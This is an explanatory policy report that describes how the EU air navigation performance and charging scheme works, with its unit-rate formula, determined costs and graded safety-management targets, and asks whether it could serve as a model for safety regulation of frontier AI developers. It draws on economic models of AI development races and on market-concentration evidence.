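# European air navigation performance and risk-sharing rules as a model for safety targets on frontier AI developers

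## How European air navigation is paid for, and who the frontier AI developers are

Air navigation services are the ground-based services that aircraft need to share the sky safely. The main one is air traffic control, which relies on others such as radar, radio and weather reports. Each European Union state chooses an air navigation service provider ("provider") to control its airspace, and airlines pay for the work through charges on their flights. Under an EU performance and charging scheme in force since 2012, each state commits its provider to targets for several years at a time, and the provider's results affect how much it may charge. Airlines and providers also share some of the risk that traffic or costs will differ from the plan.

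Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are not subject to any comparable scheme. A government that wanted to set safety targets for them would face some of the difficulties that the EU faced in air traffic control. It would be dealing with very few organisations, which would know far more about their own operations than any official could. The European scheme is therefore worth studying as a possible model, but how well it fits depends a good deal on why Europe needed it.

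### One provider for each block of airspace

En-route control covers aircraft between airports. Terminal control, which covers aircraft around an airport, is a separate service with its own charges. A controller's first job is to keep aircraft apart. Controllers can handle only so many aircraft at once, so traffic also has to be kept within that limit. When too many flights are due to cross the same airspace in the same hour, some get a later take-off time and wait on the ground. For airlines, these delays are the clearest sign that a provider is short of capacity.

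Air traffic control is not well suited to competition. A controller can keep aircraft apart only by tracking and instructing all of them. If two rival companies each guided their own customers through the same airspace, neither could guarantee a safe distance between its aircraft and the other's.

There is also a legal reason. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of civil aviation, every state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and EU law treats air traffic control as an exercise of that public authority. Article 8 of the current basic law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2803 on the implementation of the Single European Sky* (2024), requires member states to ensure that only the provider they designate offers air traffic services in a given block of airspace. EU competition rules do not apply to air traffic control because it is a public function, not an economic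 one.

Article 8 also limits who may hold the right. The provider must have a safety certificate, meet national security and defence requirements, and have its principal place of business in a member state. Member states or their nationals must own more than 50% of it and effectively control it, unless the EU has agreed otherwise with a non-EU country. Since ownership by nationals counts, a mainly private company can qualify, but most providers are fully state-owned, as the European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of the Single European Sky Performance and Charging Schemes* (2018) noted.

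States have wide discretion in choosing a provider. They must review its rights and obligations periodically and may run a new designation process, but they may also designate the same provider again. A provider that performs badly therefore faces little threat of losing its business to a better one. The European Court of Auditors' *Single European Sky* (2017) concluded that near-monopoly conditions allowed providers to dictate the terms on which airlines received the service. An airline can avoid a provider only by flying around its airspace. The report found that airlines often chose longer routes through cheaper airspace, which reduces their charges but burns more fuel.

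### What an airline pays for one flight

EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026) lists €11.8 billion in en-route charges billed in 2025 and 11.1 million flights, which comes to a little over €1,000 a flight. The total was €3.9 billion higher than in 2019, although the number of flights had only just returned to its 2019 level. In its 2018 evaluation, the Commission estimated that air navigation charges made up 6% to 20% of an airline's operating costs, excluding fuel.

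Each flight pays separately for every charging zone it crosses, and a zone is usually one country's airspace. The bill depends on a quantity, the service unit, and a price, the unit rate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/317* (2019), which contains the detailed rules of the scheme, has the formula:

service units = (kilometres flown in the zone ÷ 100) × √(maximum take-off weight in tonnes ÷ 50)

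charge = service units × unit rate

For example, an aircraft with a maximum take-off weight of 78 tonnes, about that of an Airbus A320, might cross 500 km of a zone without landing there. The distance factor is 500 ÷ 100 = 5. The weight factor is √(78 ÷ 50), or 1.249, which the rules round to 1.25. The flight therefore uses 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 service units. If the unit rate is €100, the airline pays €625.

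The distance in the formula is the straight line (strictly, the great circle) between the points where the aircraft actually enters and leaves the zone, so a detour inside the zone adds nothing to the charge. The formula subtracts 20 km for each take-off or landing in the zone, because terminal charges cover that part of the flight. If the same aircraft had taken off inside the zone, it would have paid for 480 km, or €600. Because the formula uses the square root of weight, an aircraft four times as heavy pays twice as much. The weight is the certified maximum, so a half-empty aircraft pays the same as a full one.

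The €100 rate belongs to an invented provider used as a running example. Its costs for the year are €100 million, and it expects to handle 1 million service units, so each unit has to bring in €100. Real rates in force from 1 January 2026 include €34.70 for Ireland, €79.58 for France and €97.89 for Germany, according to Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025). At these rates, the 500 km flight would cost about €217 in Irish airspace and €612 in German airspace. The average rate across the whole system in 2025 was €62.82 on 188.7 million service units, according to EUROCONTROL.

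### Full cost recovery and its fault

Until 2012 the unit rate followed the provider's costs, under a system usually called full cost recovery. According to a trade press report, ATC Network's *Cost-Recovery pricing of Air Traffic Control must go*, providers set their 2010 charges by adding any loss carried forward to the costs they expected for the year, then dividing the total by the traffic they forecast.

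Suppose the invented provider had worked under that system and traffic had come in 10% below forecast. It would have billed 900,000 service units at €100 and collected €90 million, and the €10 million gap would have been added to a later year's charges. If costs that year were still €100 million and the forecast was now 900,000 units, the new rate would have been €110 million ÷ 900,000, or about €122. Airlines would have paid 22% more per unit even though they were flying 10% less than first forecast.

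In 2002, FlightGlobal reported that charges across Europe had risen by an average of 12% while airlines' activity was down 17.6% on the year before. The head of the Association of European Airlines complained of providers that "whatever they choose to spend, they can recover it from their airline customers". It happened again in the financial crisis. In 2009 providers' costs rose by 2% and traffic fell by 6.3%, so the cost for each unit of traffic rose by nearly 9%. Xavier Fron, who ran the Eurocontrol unit that monitored providers, told FlightGlobal that the burden was about €600 million. Airlines would pay it in 2011, because providers normally passed on a shortfall two years late.

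Full cost recovery also gave a provider no financial reason to be efficient. If the invented provider had cut its costs to €95 million, its charges would have fallen by €5 million and it would have kept none of the saving. If its costs had risen to €105 million, airlines would have paid the difference. The providers disliked this too. Ter Kuile of CANSO, their trade association, told Airline Business that cost recovery left "no room for us to manoeuvre", and he wanted financial incentives to cut costs.

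A provider's costs are mostly controllers, buildings and equipment, and none of these can be cut quickly when traffic falls. Under full cost recovery, a provider did not have to lay off controllers in a slump whom it would need again in the recovery. Any replacement had to put some pressure on providers to control costs without putting the service at risk.

### The move to targets

By 1999, delays from air traffic control restrictions had reached almost five minutes per flight, and governments had come to see fragmented national monopolies as a large part of the cause. In 2004 the EU began trying to join up its national airspaces under a programme called the Single European Sky. A second package of laws created the performance scheme in 2009. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1191/2010* (2010) then changed the charging rules so that en-route charges would finance "determined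 costs", which are fixed in advance for each year.

The invented provider's €100 million is now a determined cost, written into a performance plan before the period begins. If it spends €95 million, it keeps the €5 million difference, and if it spends €105 million, it must cover the extra €5 million itself. A provider can therefore no longer assume that airlines will cover whatever it spends, although the rules make exceptions for some costs and split the effect of unexpected traffic between provider and airlines.

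The unit rate starts as determined costs divided by forecast service units. It can then be corrected for inflation, traffic, cost differences, and rewards or penalties for performance, and public subsidies reduce it. Most corrections for a given year are applied two years later. These corrections can make the rate airlines pay in any one year differ a good deal from the unit cost the plan fixed for that year.

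Targets hold for a span of years called a reference period. There have been four:

- 2012 to 2014
- 2015 to 2019
- 2020 to 2024
- 2025 to 2029

The scheme divides performance into four areas, each with a main indicator for en-route service.

| Performance area | Main indicator |
|---|---|
| Safety | Effectiveness of safety management, a questionnaire that grades how well the provider manages safety, from level A to level D |
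| Environment | Extra distance that aircraft fly compared with the shortest route, in per cent |
| Capacity | Average minutes of en-route delay per flight |
| Cost-efficiency | Determined cost per service unit |

In the first period, the EU monitored safety without setting targets for it. Safety targets began in the second period and continue in the fourth, according to the Performance Review Board's *SES Performance and Charging Scheme*. They will end with the fourth period. From 2030, Regulation 2024/2803 provides for binding targets only in the other three performance areas, and the EU will go back to monitoring safety.

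### The bodies that run the scheme

The European Commission sets the EU-wide targets and approves each state's performance plan or sends it back. In each state, a national supervisory authority drafts the plan, monitors the provider and applies the financial incentives. The Performance Review Board, a panel of seven independent experts, advises the Commission, which can disregard its advice. Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation with 41 member states, supplies the traffic forecasts, collects the charges and manages the flow of flights across the European network. The EU Aviation Safety Agency works with the Commission on the safety indicators and helps national authorities oversee safety.

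The supervisory authority is mainly an economic regulator. The summary *Single European Sky (SES)* on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, distinguishes it from the national competent authority, which oversees safety under a different regulation and issues the provider's certificate. The two may share an organisation, but the supervisory authority must take its decisions independently. A provider must hold its certificate whatever its scores in the performance scheme. The scheme's safety targets therefore add to an ordinary system of licensing and inspection and were never meant to replace it.

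### The frontier AI developers

At the end of 2026, only a few companies train frontier AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models available to the public. Their American competitors include Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind the leaders and release many of their models as "open weights", which anyone can download and run on their own machines. All of these companies are commercial. None has an exclusive right to serve a territory, and a customer in Paris can use models from several of them.

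Frontier AI developers earn money mainly by selling access to their models. Individuals pay monthly subscriptions, though many use free versions. Businesses and programmers usually pay by the token, a fragment of text that is often a little shorter than a word. Large organisations sign contracts directly with the developer or buy through a cloud computing company. Training and running the models is very expensive because it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Google and Meta can also fund AI research from their advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have grown on investors' money as well as sales.

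A token is like a service unit in that the customer's bill depends on how many are used. But each developer sets its own price per token and can change it at any time, taking account of what its rivals charge. No authority fixes a developer's costs in advance, so it has no determined costs to which a reward or penalty could be applied. The second running example, an invented developer, therefore has a revenue figure, €10 billion a year, but no determined costs.

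The safety of these companies' products is a public matter because much of the possible harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who are neither the firm nor its customers. If someone used a model to break into a hospital's computer network, patients who never bought anything from the developer could have their operations cancelled. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own by operating software, might damage the systems of a company that has no dealings with the agent's owner. Many researchers also worry about more extreme harms, such as models helping a small group make a biological weapon or people losing control of very capable systems. How likely those outcomes are is in dispute, but the argument from externality does not depend on them, because harms like the hospital attack also fall on outsiders.

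In air traffic control, by contrast, most of the dead when two airliners collide are passengers and crew of the airlines that pay the provider's charges. Those airlines therefore have a strong reason to care how safe the service is, and they can raise their concerns in the consultations that the scheme requires. The hospital's patients have no such consultations with an AI developer.

Developers have their own reasons to be careful. An accident can lose them customers and bring lawsuits, many of their staff care about the risks, and laws such as the EU's AI Act now place some duties on them. All the leading American developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. But a company that weighs only its own losses will spend less on preventing harm than the total harm would justify, and competition adds to the problem. A developer that delays a model for three more months of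 testing bears the whole cost of the delay and may lose customers to a rival, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

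## Test whether the firms are of the kind the scheme was built for

En-route air traffic control is a monopoly, but some of the services around it have competing suppliers. Under Article 35 of the European Commission's 2019 charging regulation, a state can take such a service out of most of the scheme if it is "subject to market conditions". Applying this test to frontier AI developers helps separate the rules that only make sense for a monopoly from the rest.

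### Services that can leave the scheme

Article 35 covers terminal control and several supporting services, such as radar and radio systems, weather reports and air traffic data. En-route control is not on the list, so a state cannot exempt it.

An exempt service no longer has cost-efficiency targets, determined costs, traffic or cost risk sharing, or financial rewards and penalties for capacity and environment. For terminal control, the state also stops setting a unit rate. Safety targets still apply, so a company that wins an airport's contract in open competition must reach the required grade for safety management.

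To show that a market exists, a state must have its supervisory authority assess the service against criteria in Annex X of the regulation. The state then consults the airlines, publishes the assessment and asks the Commission to agree. The authority must repeat the assessment regularly, and if the conditions no longer hold, the state has to bring the service back into the scheme.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2803* (2024) takes a similar approach to airports. Under Article 11, a state may allow airports to buy air traffic control through a tender. The winner needs a safety certificate, and the airport must include service quality requirements in the tender. Article 11(7) exempts the winner from performance targets, but the winner must still send data on its performance, including safety, to the supervisory authority, which passes the data to the Commission.

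So where the EU finds competition, it stops controlling costs and prices but keeps the certificate and the supply of safety information.

### The Annex X criteria applied to frontier AI

The first of the five relevant criteria in Annex X is how freely a provider can enter or leave the market. The authority looks at legal and economic barriers, the length and value of contracts, and whether staff and equipment can pass from one provider to the next. Frontier AI has few legal barriers, and many customers pay by the month or by the token, but the economic barrier is high. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten American companies able to produce them.

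Customers must also be free to choose their provider. For an airport, this includes the option of running its own control tower. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does something similar. Switching developers can be expensive, however, if a business has built its software around one model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a 2026 economic model, allows for switching costs of this kind.

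The third criterion is whether competition exists or is a credible prospect. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that frontier model use was divided among a dozen providers, with an index of about 1,150. That is as concentrated as a market of eight or nine equally sized firms, and well below the 1,800 threshold American authorities use for a highly concentrated market.

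The result depends on which models count as part of the market. If only the strongest count, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share that market equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3,333. Such a market would still be far less concentrated than air navigation over France, where an airline has only one provider.

Annex X also covers the pressure on airports to keep costs down. An airport chooses the provider, but airlines may end up paying, so the authority checks whether the airport has a reason to bargain. Most AI customers spend their own money, so they already have one.

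Finally, a provider that also sells en-route control must keep separate accounts, so that it cannot use income from its monopoly to undercut rivals for an airport contract. Frontier AI meets this condition less well, because Google, Meta and xAI all have other businesses that could support their AI work. An authority would need separate accounts for the AI business to know whether its prices covered its costs.

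An authority would probably find that frontier AI is subject to market conditions, despite doubts about the cost of entry and the accounts. Under the EU's rules, cost targets, risk sharing and financial incentives would then no longer apply. But the Annex X criteria are meant to show whether buyers can protect themselves on price and service. They do not cover people who buy nothing, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with the help of a model.

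The firms also compete differently. Airports award a contract by tender, and the winner then works alone until the contract ends. The airport can put its requirements into the tender. AI developers compete for customers every day, and no single buyer writes a specification that all of them must meet. If governments want a minimum standard of safety, they have to set it themselves.

### Private ownership does not create competition

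Most European providers belong to the state, while all the frontier developers are commercial. The UK's en-route provider, NATS (En Route) plc (NERL), shows that the scheme can also suit private firms.

The British government sold part of NERL's parent company, NATS, in 2001 and kept 49%. A consortium of airlines and a pension fund holds about 42%, staff hold 5%, and the owner of Heathrow Airport holds the rest. Private shareholders have a small majority, but NERL is still the only company that may control en-route traffic over the UK.

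The UK is no longer in the EU scheme, but its Civil Aviation Authority regulates NERL in much the same way. The current price control, NR23, which runs from 2023 to 2027, fixes the costs that NERL may recover from airlines, splits the traffic risk between them, and rewards or penalises NERL according to its delays. Private ownership did not remove the need for this regulation, even when a fall in traffic caused a financial crisis at NERL soon after the sale.

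NATS also has a company that competes to run airport control towers. Gatwick Airport replaced it with a subsidiary of Germany's provider in 2016 and went back to NATS in 2022. The tower company and NERL have the same owners, but only NERL is legally protected from competition, and only NERL needs a price control.

Whether an AI developer faces competition depends little on who owns it. If a government bought one of the leading developers, that developer would still have to compete with the others. If all but one of them dropped out, the survivor would have a monopoly even if its shareholders were private.

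### Overcharging and underspending

Determined costs exist to stop a monopoly from overcharging and letting its costs grow. The invented developer, with revenue of €10 billion, needs no such rule because its rivals limit what it can charge and it already keeps every euro it saves, including any it saves on safety testing. A cost-efficiency target would add to the pressure to cut costs that it already faces from competition.

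A competing developer's more likely problem is spending too little on safety. Suppose €100 million of extra safety work would reduce the expected harm from its models by €400 million, of which €60 million would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers, and €340 million on outsiders. The work is worth a net €300 million to society, but the developer would lose €40 million by doing it.

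If the work also delays a new model, and €150 million of profit goes to rivals in the meantime, the developer's loss rises to €190 million. Society is hardly worse off, since the rivals gain most of what the developer loses, but the developer has much more reason to skip the work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both effects, and adds that companies have even less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed or hard to trace. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but there is little evidence yet of how well these work over time.

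The threat of lawsuits may not be enough to correct this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI firms probably see falling behind competitors as a greater danger to their survival than a rare and uncertain liability. It proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophe, because an insurer does not have to choose between working on safety and developing the next product.

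### A model of the race

Economists have tried to work out how much the racing matters. In a simple early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every competitor gets nothing. Each one is tempted to cut safety a little to raise its score, and each cut encourages the others to do the same.

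*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has a more detailed version. It covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

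Speed affects a developer in three ways:

- **Danger.** There is some risk of catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, throughout the period. Safety research gradually reduces it, so a slower developer reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety. It also spends longer at each level, which adds some risk. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the value of all of them.
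- **The prize.** One developer wins a commercial prize. An earlier arrival improves the odds but does not guarantee a win. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are level.
- **Waiting.** Money that arrives later is worth less, by 0.25% a month.

A developer slows down only if one more month of delay removes enough danger to make up for what it loses by waiting. Gan calls the amount of danger that a month must remove the "hurdle", and compares two cases:

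hurdle when developers race = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

hurdle under a common rule = r

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount of 0.25%, κ measures how much arriving early helps a developer win the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. N multiplies r because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The term with κ is there because a faster developer takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. When one rule sets the same speed for everybody, nobody can get ahead, and the industry counts all of the danger.

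With three developers, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The hurdle under a common rule is 0.25%, 33 times lower.

Suppose the invented developer races two identical rivals for a prize worth €60 billion, and each of the three also has €20 billion that it keeps whoever wins. With a one-third chance of the prize, each has €40 billion at stake. If the invented developer speeds up enough to arrive one month earlier, then at Gan's racing speed:

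- it gains about €0.1 billion because the money comes sooner;
- its chance of the prize rises from 33.3% to 35.0%, which is worth about €1 billion and comes entirely from its rivals;
- the extra danger costs it 2.75% of its stake, or €1.1 billion;
- the same danger costs its two rivals €2.2 billion between them.

The developer breaks even, so it has no reason to slow down, while its rivals lose about €3.2 billion. If all three arrived a month later, each would give up €0.1 billion and avoid an expected loss of €3.3 billion.

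Gan's main results are as follows.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

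These percentages rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would spend exactly half their computing power on capability. If the starting probability is 25% instead, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle is only about seven times the common one. If the starting probability is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although those figures are not conditional on a fast takeoff and so should be lower than his. The model also leaves out the money developers earn from customers along the way, and it counts only the developers' own losses, not the harm to everyone else.

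A rule for a single developer does much less than a rule for all, and this result matters for designing safety targets even if the exact numbers are wrong. When one of Gan's three developers slows to the coordinated pace, the other two ease off only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule achieves.

Developers may use up part of any gain in safety by going faster. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the probability would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers speed up, so it falls only to 66%. If a regulator made every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability would still be 54%, because they would all put the rest into capability.

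In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

Air traffic control is outside EU competition law, but AI developers are ordinary businesses, and an agreement among them to slow down could break competition law. A common limit on speed is legally safer if a government imposes it than if the developers agree on it themselves.

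### When rivals may hold back

In Gan's model, each developer picks one speed and sticks to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and watch each other. Safety improves at a steady rate in the background. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, but the danger grows once it goes beyond that. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

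Both firms race if going too far carries little danger. If the danger is high, racing is no longer stable, and both keep pace with safety without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. So rivalry does not always lead to a race, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may have meant it when they supported slowing the frontier in September 2026.

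There are two reasons not to rely on this result. Firms in the model hold back only because a disaster would destroy their own profits, so the result offers little protection against harms that fall mainly on outsiders, such as an attack on a hospital. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to keep up when firms can hide their newest systems for a time, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Even a regulator that sets no targets therefore has good reason to collect information from all the developers, much as happens with airport control providers under Article 11(7).

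*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) goes further in questioning whether competition matters. In its theoretical model, a developer bargains with the businesses that use its AI. When several developers compete for those businesses, they earn lower fees but invest the same amount in safety. That is plausible for safety that customers notice and will pay for, such as an AI that does not delete their files. The result is much less informative about a race in which being first is worth a fortune, or about harm to people who are not part of the bargain.

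### The case for treating frontier AI as a utility

If a race is the main problem, one developer might be safer than five. In Gan's formula, the racing hurdle falls to the common one when there is only one developer. Some economists and lawyers think the market may be heading toward a single developer anyway, and that governments should prepare to regulate AI much as they regulate electricity networks.

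The economic argument is that frontier AI tends toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Suppose the invented developer spends €3 billion of its €10 billion on training. A rival with an equally good model must spend about €3 billion too, so customers as a group pay for much the same training twice. Once a model exists, serving another customer costs far less. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek make this case in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), and also cite the advantages of moving first and the scarcity of data, computing power and skilled staff. They wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to newcomers, and regulators to set safety and other standards for the most capable models. They saw a risk that competitors may cut corners on safety, but also that a single flaw would affect everyone if everyone depended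 on one model.

Lawyers who looked at the whole supply chain have reached a similar conclusion. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) warned that concentration in the layers beneath AI products could raise prices, harm users and threaten national security. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argued that governments should borrow from the laws on networks and utilities, for example by stopping the owner of an essential service from favouring some customers over others.

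Events since then have weakened the case that frontier models are a natural monopoly. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025 as matching or beating those of the American giants with a fraction of their resources. A market that a small firm can enter so cheaply is hard to call a natural monopoly. Akimitsu's index of 1,150 for 2026 is further evidence against one. Open-weight models also limit what any developer can charge for work that a slightly older model can do.

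The argument is stronger further up the supply chain. By Akimitsu's measure, advanced packaging of AI chips scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them. Cloud computing, which many developers rely on, scores only 1,410. So chipmakers and their equipment suppliers most resemble en-route control, and many of them are beyond the reach of any one country's regulator. Akimitsu concludes that governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy there.

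If training costs keep rising, perhaps only one or two developers will be able to afford the strongest models, and price controls might then make sense. A regulator could sensibly follow Article 35 by leaving prices alone for now, repeating the market assessment every few years, and introducing cost rules only if competition disappeared. Even then, price controls would not be enough. A single developer would have no rival to race, but it would still pay nothing for harm to outsiders unless a court or regulator made it pay.

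### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have proposed the European air navigation scheme as a model for frontier AI, so nobody has yet criticized the comparison. Existing proposals draw on other industries. Vipra and Korinek, and Narechania and Sitaraman, draw on competition and utility law, and the insurance proposal relies on private insurers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is the closest in form to the European scheme. They would regulate the company instead of each model, as American law does with banks and insurers, and they suggest that the rules could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year.

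That resembles the way a performance plan covers everything a provider does in its airspace. It would also suit an industry with few firms, and in this respect frontier AI is like air traffic control. With so few firms, a regulator can get to know each one well and could compare rivals when it sets targets.

The regulator would also know less than the firms. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. It recommends beginning with broad principles under close supervision and adding detailed rules later. A numerical safety target is a very detailed rule, so it needs a measure that both the regulator and the developers can trust.

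## Choose what to measure as safety

The European scheme sets no target for accidents or near misses, although counting accidents is the most direct way to measure safety. Its safety target is a grade for how well a provider manages safety. National authorities also record near misses, but a provider can have more of them than the year before and still meet every target. A regulator of frontier AI developers would also have to choose between counting harm and grading the effort to prevent it, and it would have far fewer events to count.

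### Near misses in the European rules

The European Commission's 2019 charging regulation contains two occurrence rates, which relate the number of safety events to the amount of traffic:

runway incursion rate = runway incursions with a safety impact ÷ take-offs and landings

separation infringement rate = separation infringements with a safety impact ÷ controlled flight hours

A runway incursion happens when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on the protected area of a runway. A separation infringement happens when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow.

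Authorities calculate a broad and a narrow version of each rate. The broad version includes every event at a state's airports or in its airspace. The narrow version includes only events to which air traffic control, or its radio, navigation and radar systems, contributed. If a pilot ignored a correct instruction and flew too close to another aircraft, the event would raise only the broad rate. The narrow rate is therefore a fairer measure of the provider's performance.

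The regulation treats both rates only as "indicators for monitoring" and sets no targets for them. One good reason is that the numbers are small. If all the invented provider's traffic is Airbus A320s flying at 800 km/h, its 1 million service units amount to about 100,000 flight hours. Suppose it averages 10 separation infringements a year. Even if the underlying risk never changed, chance alone would produce 15 or more in about one year out of twelve, and the provider would miss a target of no more than 10 in about four years out of ten.

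A target would also discourage reporting. Many occurrences come to light because a controller or pilot reports them, so a provider with a target for low numbers would benefit when occurrences went unreported. Aviation tries to protect reporting through "just culture", the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes. The European Union's 2024 regulation calls on member states to uphold it.

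Even without a target, people disagree about the counts. The *Performance Review Report* (2025) from Eurocontrol's Performance Review Commission, which is separate from the EU's review body, found that safety incidents in the Eurocontrol area rose in 2023, the latest year with data. *How to manage more traffic in less airspace* (2024), from the providers' trade association CANSO, said its European members had fewer safety-related incidents in 2023 than the year before. The two statements cover different groups of countries, so both may be right.

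The Performance Review Commission has begun to look for risky events directly in flight-track data and is studying the alerts that onboard collision-avoidance systems give to pilots. Neither method depends on someone choosing to file a report.

### The two roles of the safety grade

The indicator with a target is the effectiveness of safety management. The Performance Review Body, an EU panel since replaced by the Performance Review Board, issued its *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4* (the fourth reference period) in 2023. The advice treats safety both as an area in which providers should keep improving and as a control on the targets for environment, capacity and cost.

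The control role matters because providers can meet the other targets in ways that make flying less safe. A provider under pressure to shorten routes and cut delays might change its procedures and handle more aircraft with less room for error. The panel expected such pressure in the fourth period, along with risks from new technology and from traffic diverted by the war in Ukraine. It wanted better safety management to catch these problems early.

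The Performance Review Body also noted that the performance scheme is not meant to manage safety, and that the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses specific hazards through its own rules and its European Plan for Aviation Safety.

### How a provider gets its grade

EASA writes a questionnaire, the provider answers it, and the national supervisory authority verifies the answers. The version for the third period had 100 questions on five objectives:

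- **Safety policy and objectives**, including emergency planning and the place of safety in business plans
- **Safety risk management**, which means finding hazards and reducing them
- **Safety assurance**, which means checking that the measures work
- **Safety promotion**, mainly training and spreading the lessons of past incidents
- **Safety culture**, including just culture

The Performance Review Body describes four levels for each answer.

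| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Informal arrangements | The organisation has no agreed process, and practice may depend on who is doing the task |
| B | Defined | A process exists, but the provider has not fully implemented, documented or consistently applied it |
| C | Managed | The provider has fully documented the process and applies it consistently |
| D | Assured | The provider has evidence that it applies the process properly and that the results are positive and measurable |

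The lowest answer decides the level for the whole objective, so a provider cannot make up for a weak answer with strong ones. Risk management had three questions in the third period, and a provider with two answers at D and one at C was at level C. The drawback is that a provider that falls short on one question can get the same level as one that falls short on all of them. The panel therefore also counted how many of the 100 questions each provider had answered at the target level.

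The step from C to D matters most to anyone borrowing this scheme. A provider can reach C with good procedures that everyone follows, but to reach D it needs evidence that those procedures work.

Much of the questionnaire's content comes from the industry, while public bodies decide which level providers must reach. EASA bases the questionnaire on the Standard of Excellence, a guide to safety management published by the industry body CANSO. For the fourth period, EASA had its inspection team review the latest edition for requirements that might be excessive. The team supported the update but thought some requirements were too demanding for their level.

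### How providers scored

For the second period, the first with safety targets, the Commission asked for level C in safety culture and level D in the other four objectives. In 2015, the period's first year, 30 of the 31 providers already met the culture target, and 11 met the targets for the other objectives. By the end of 2019, all 31 met the culture target and 27 exceeded it. The other targets were met by 28 providers, all but those of Cyprus, Latvia and Sweden.

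The Performance Review Body concluded that the targets were achievable, but that some, such as those for safety culture, had not been challenging enough. EASA rewrote the questionnaire for the third period, and the panel expected providers to drop one level as a result. EASA revised it again for the fourth period. Among other changes, the new version was to cover controllers' fatigue, and some practices that had earned a D would earn only a C.

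The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024) sets the levels for the fourth period. Providers must reach them by the end of 2029.

| Objective | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | C | C | C |
| Safety policy and objectives | D | C | C |
| Safety risk management | D | D | D |
| Safety assurance | D | C | C |
| Safety promotion | D | C | C |
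| Questionnaire | Original | Harder | Harder again |

The EU's standards rose after 2019, although the letters make it look as if they were relaxed and then left alone. Providers now have to do more to earn the same letter. The panel recalculated the 2022 results on the assumption that the new questionnaire would lower every provider by one level. Of 36 providers, 18 had been at level D in risk management, and none were after the recalculation.

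Providers progressed faster in the third period than the panel had expected. By 2022, 16 of the 36 providers already met all the targets for 2024, and another 11 needed to improve on only one or two questions. When the 2023 results came out, the European Commission (2024) called safety performance strong and expected most providers to meet their targets on time.

Making the questionnaire harder kept the target from becoming a formality, but it also means that nobody can use the grades to show that European providers managed safety better in 2025 than in 2015. The Commission acknowledged in its 2024 decision that targets for the third and fourth periods are not directly comparable.

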